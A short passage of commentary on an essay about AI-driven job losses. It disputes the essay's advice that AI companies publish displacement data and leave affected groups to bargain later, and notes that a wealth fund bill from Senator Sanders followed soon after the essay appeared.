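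The essay nevertheless warns AI companies against designing a settlement in advance. It argues that lasting social contracts come from conflict between organised groups, and that companies should instead publish data on AI use and job losses so that the people affected can bargain later. This is a reasonable objection to letting companies write the terms, but a weaker reason for the public to wait, because data will not help people bargain if they have lost the power to strike or vote a government out.

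Politics can also move faster than polls suggest. In May, the essay found no bill that proposed populist measures in anticipation of mass displacement, and little sign that Senator Sanders's ideas would soon become concrete proposals. He introduced his wealth fund bill the following month.
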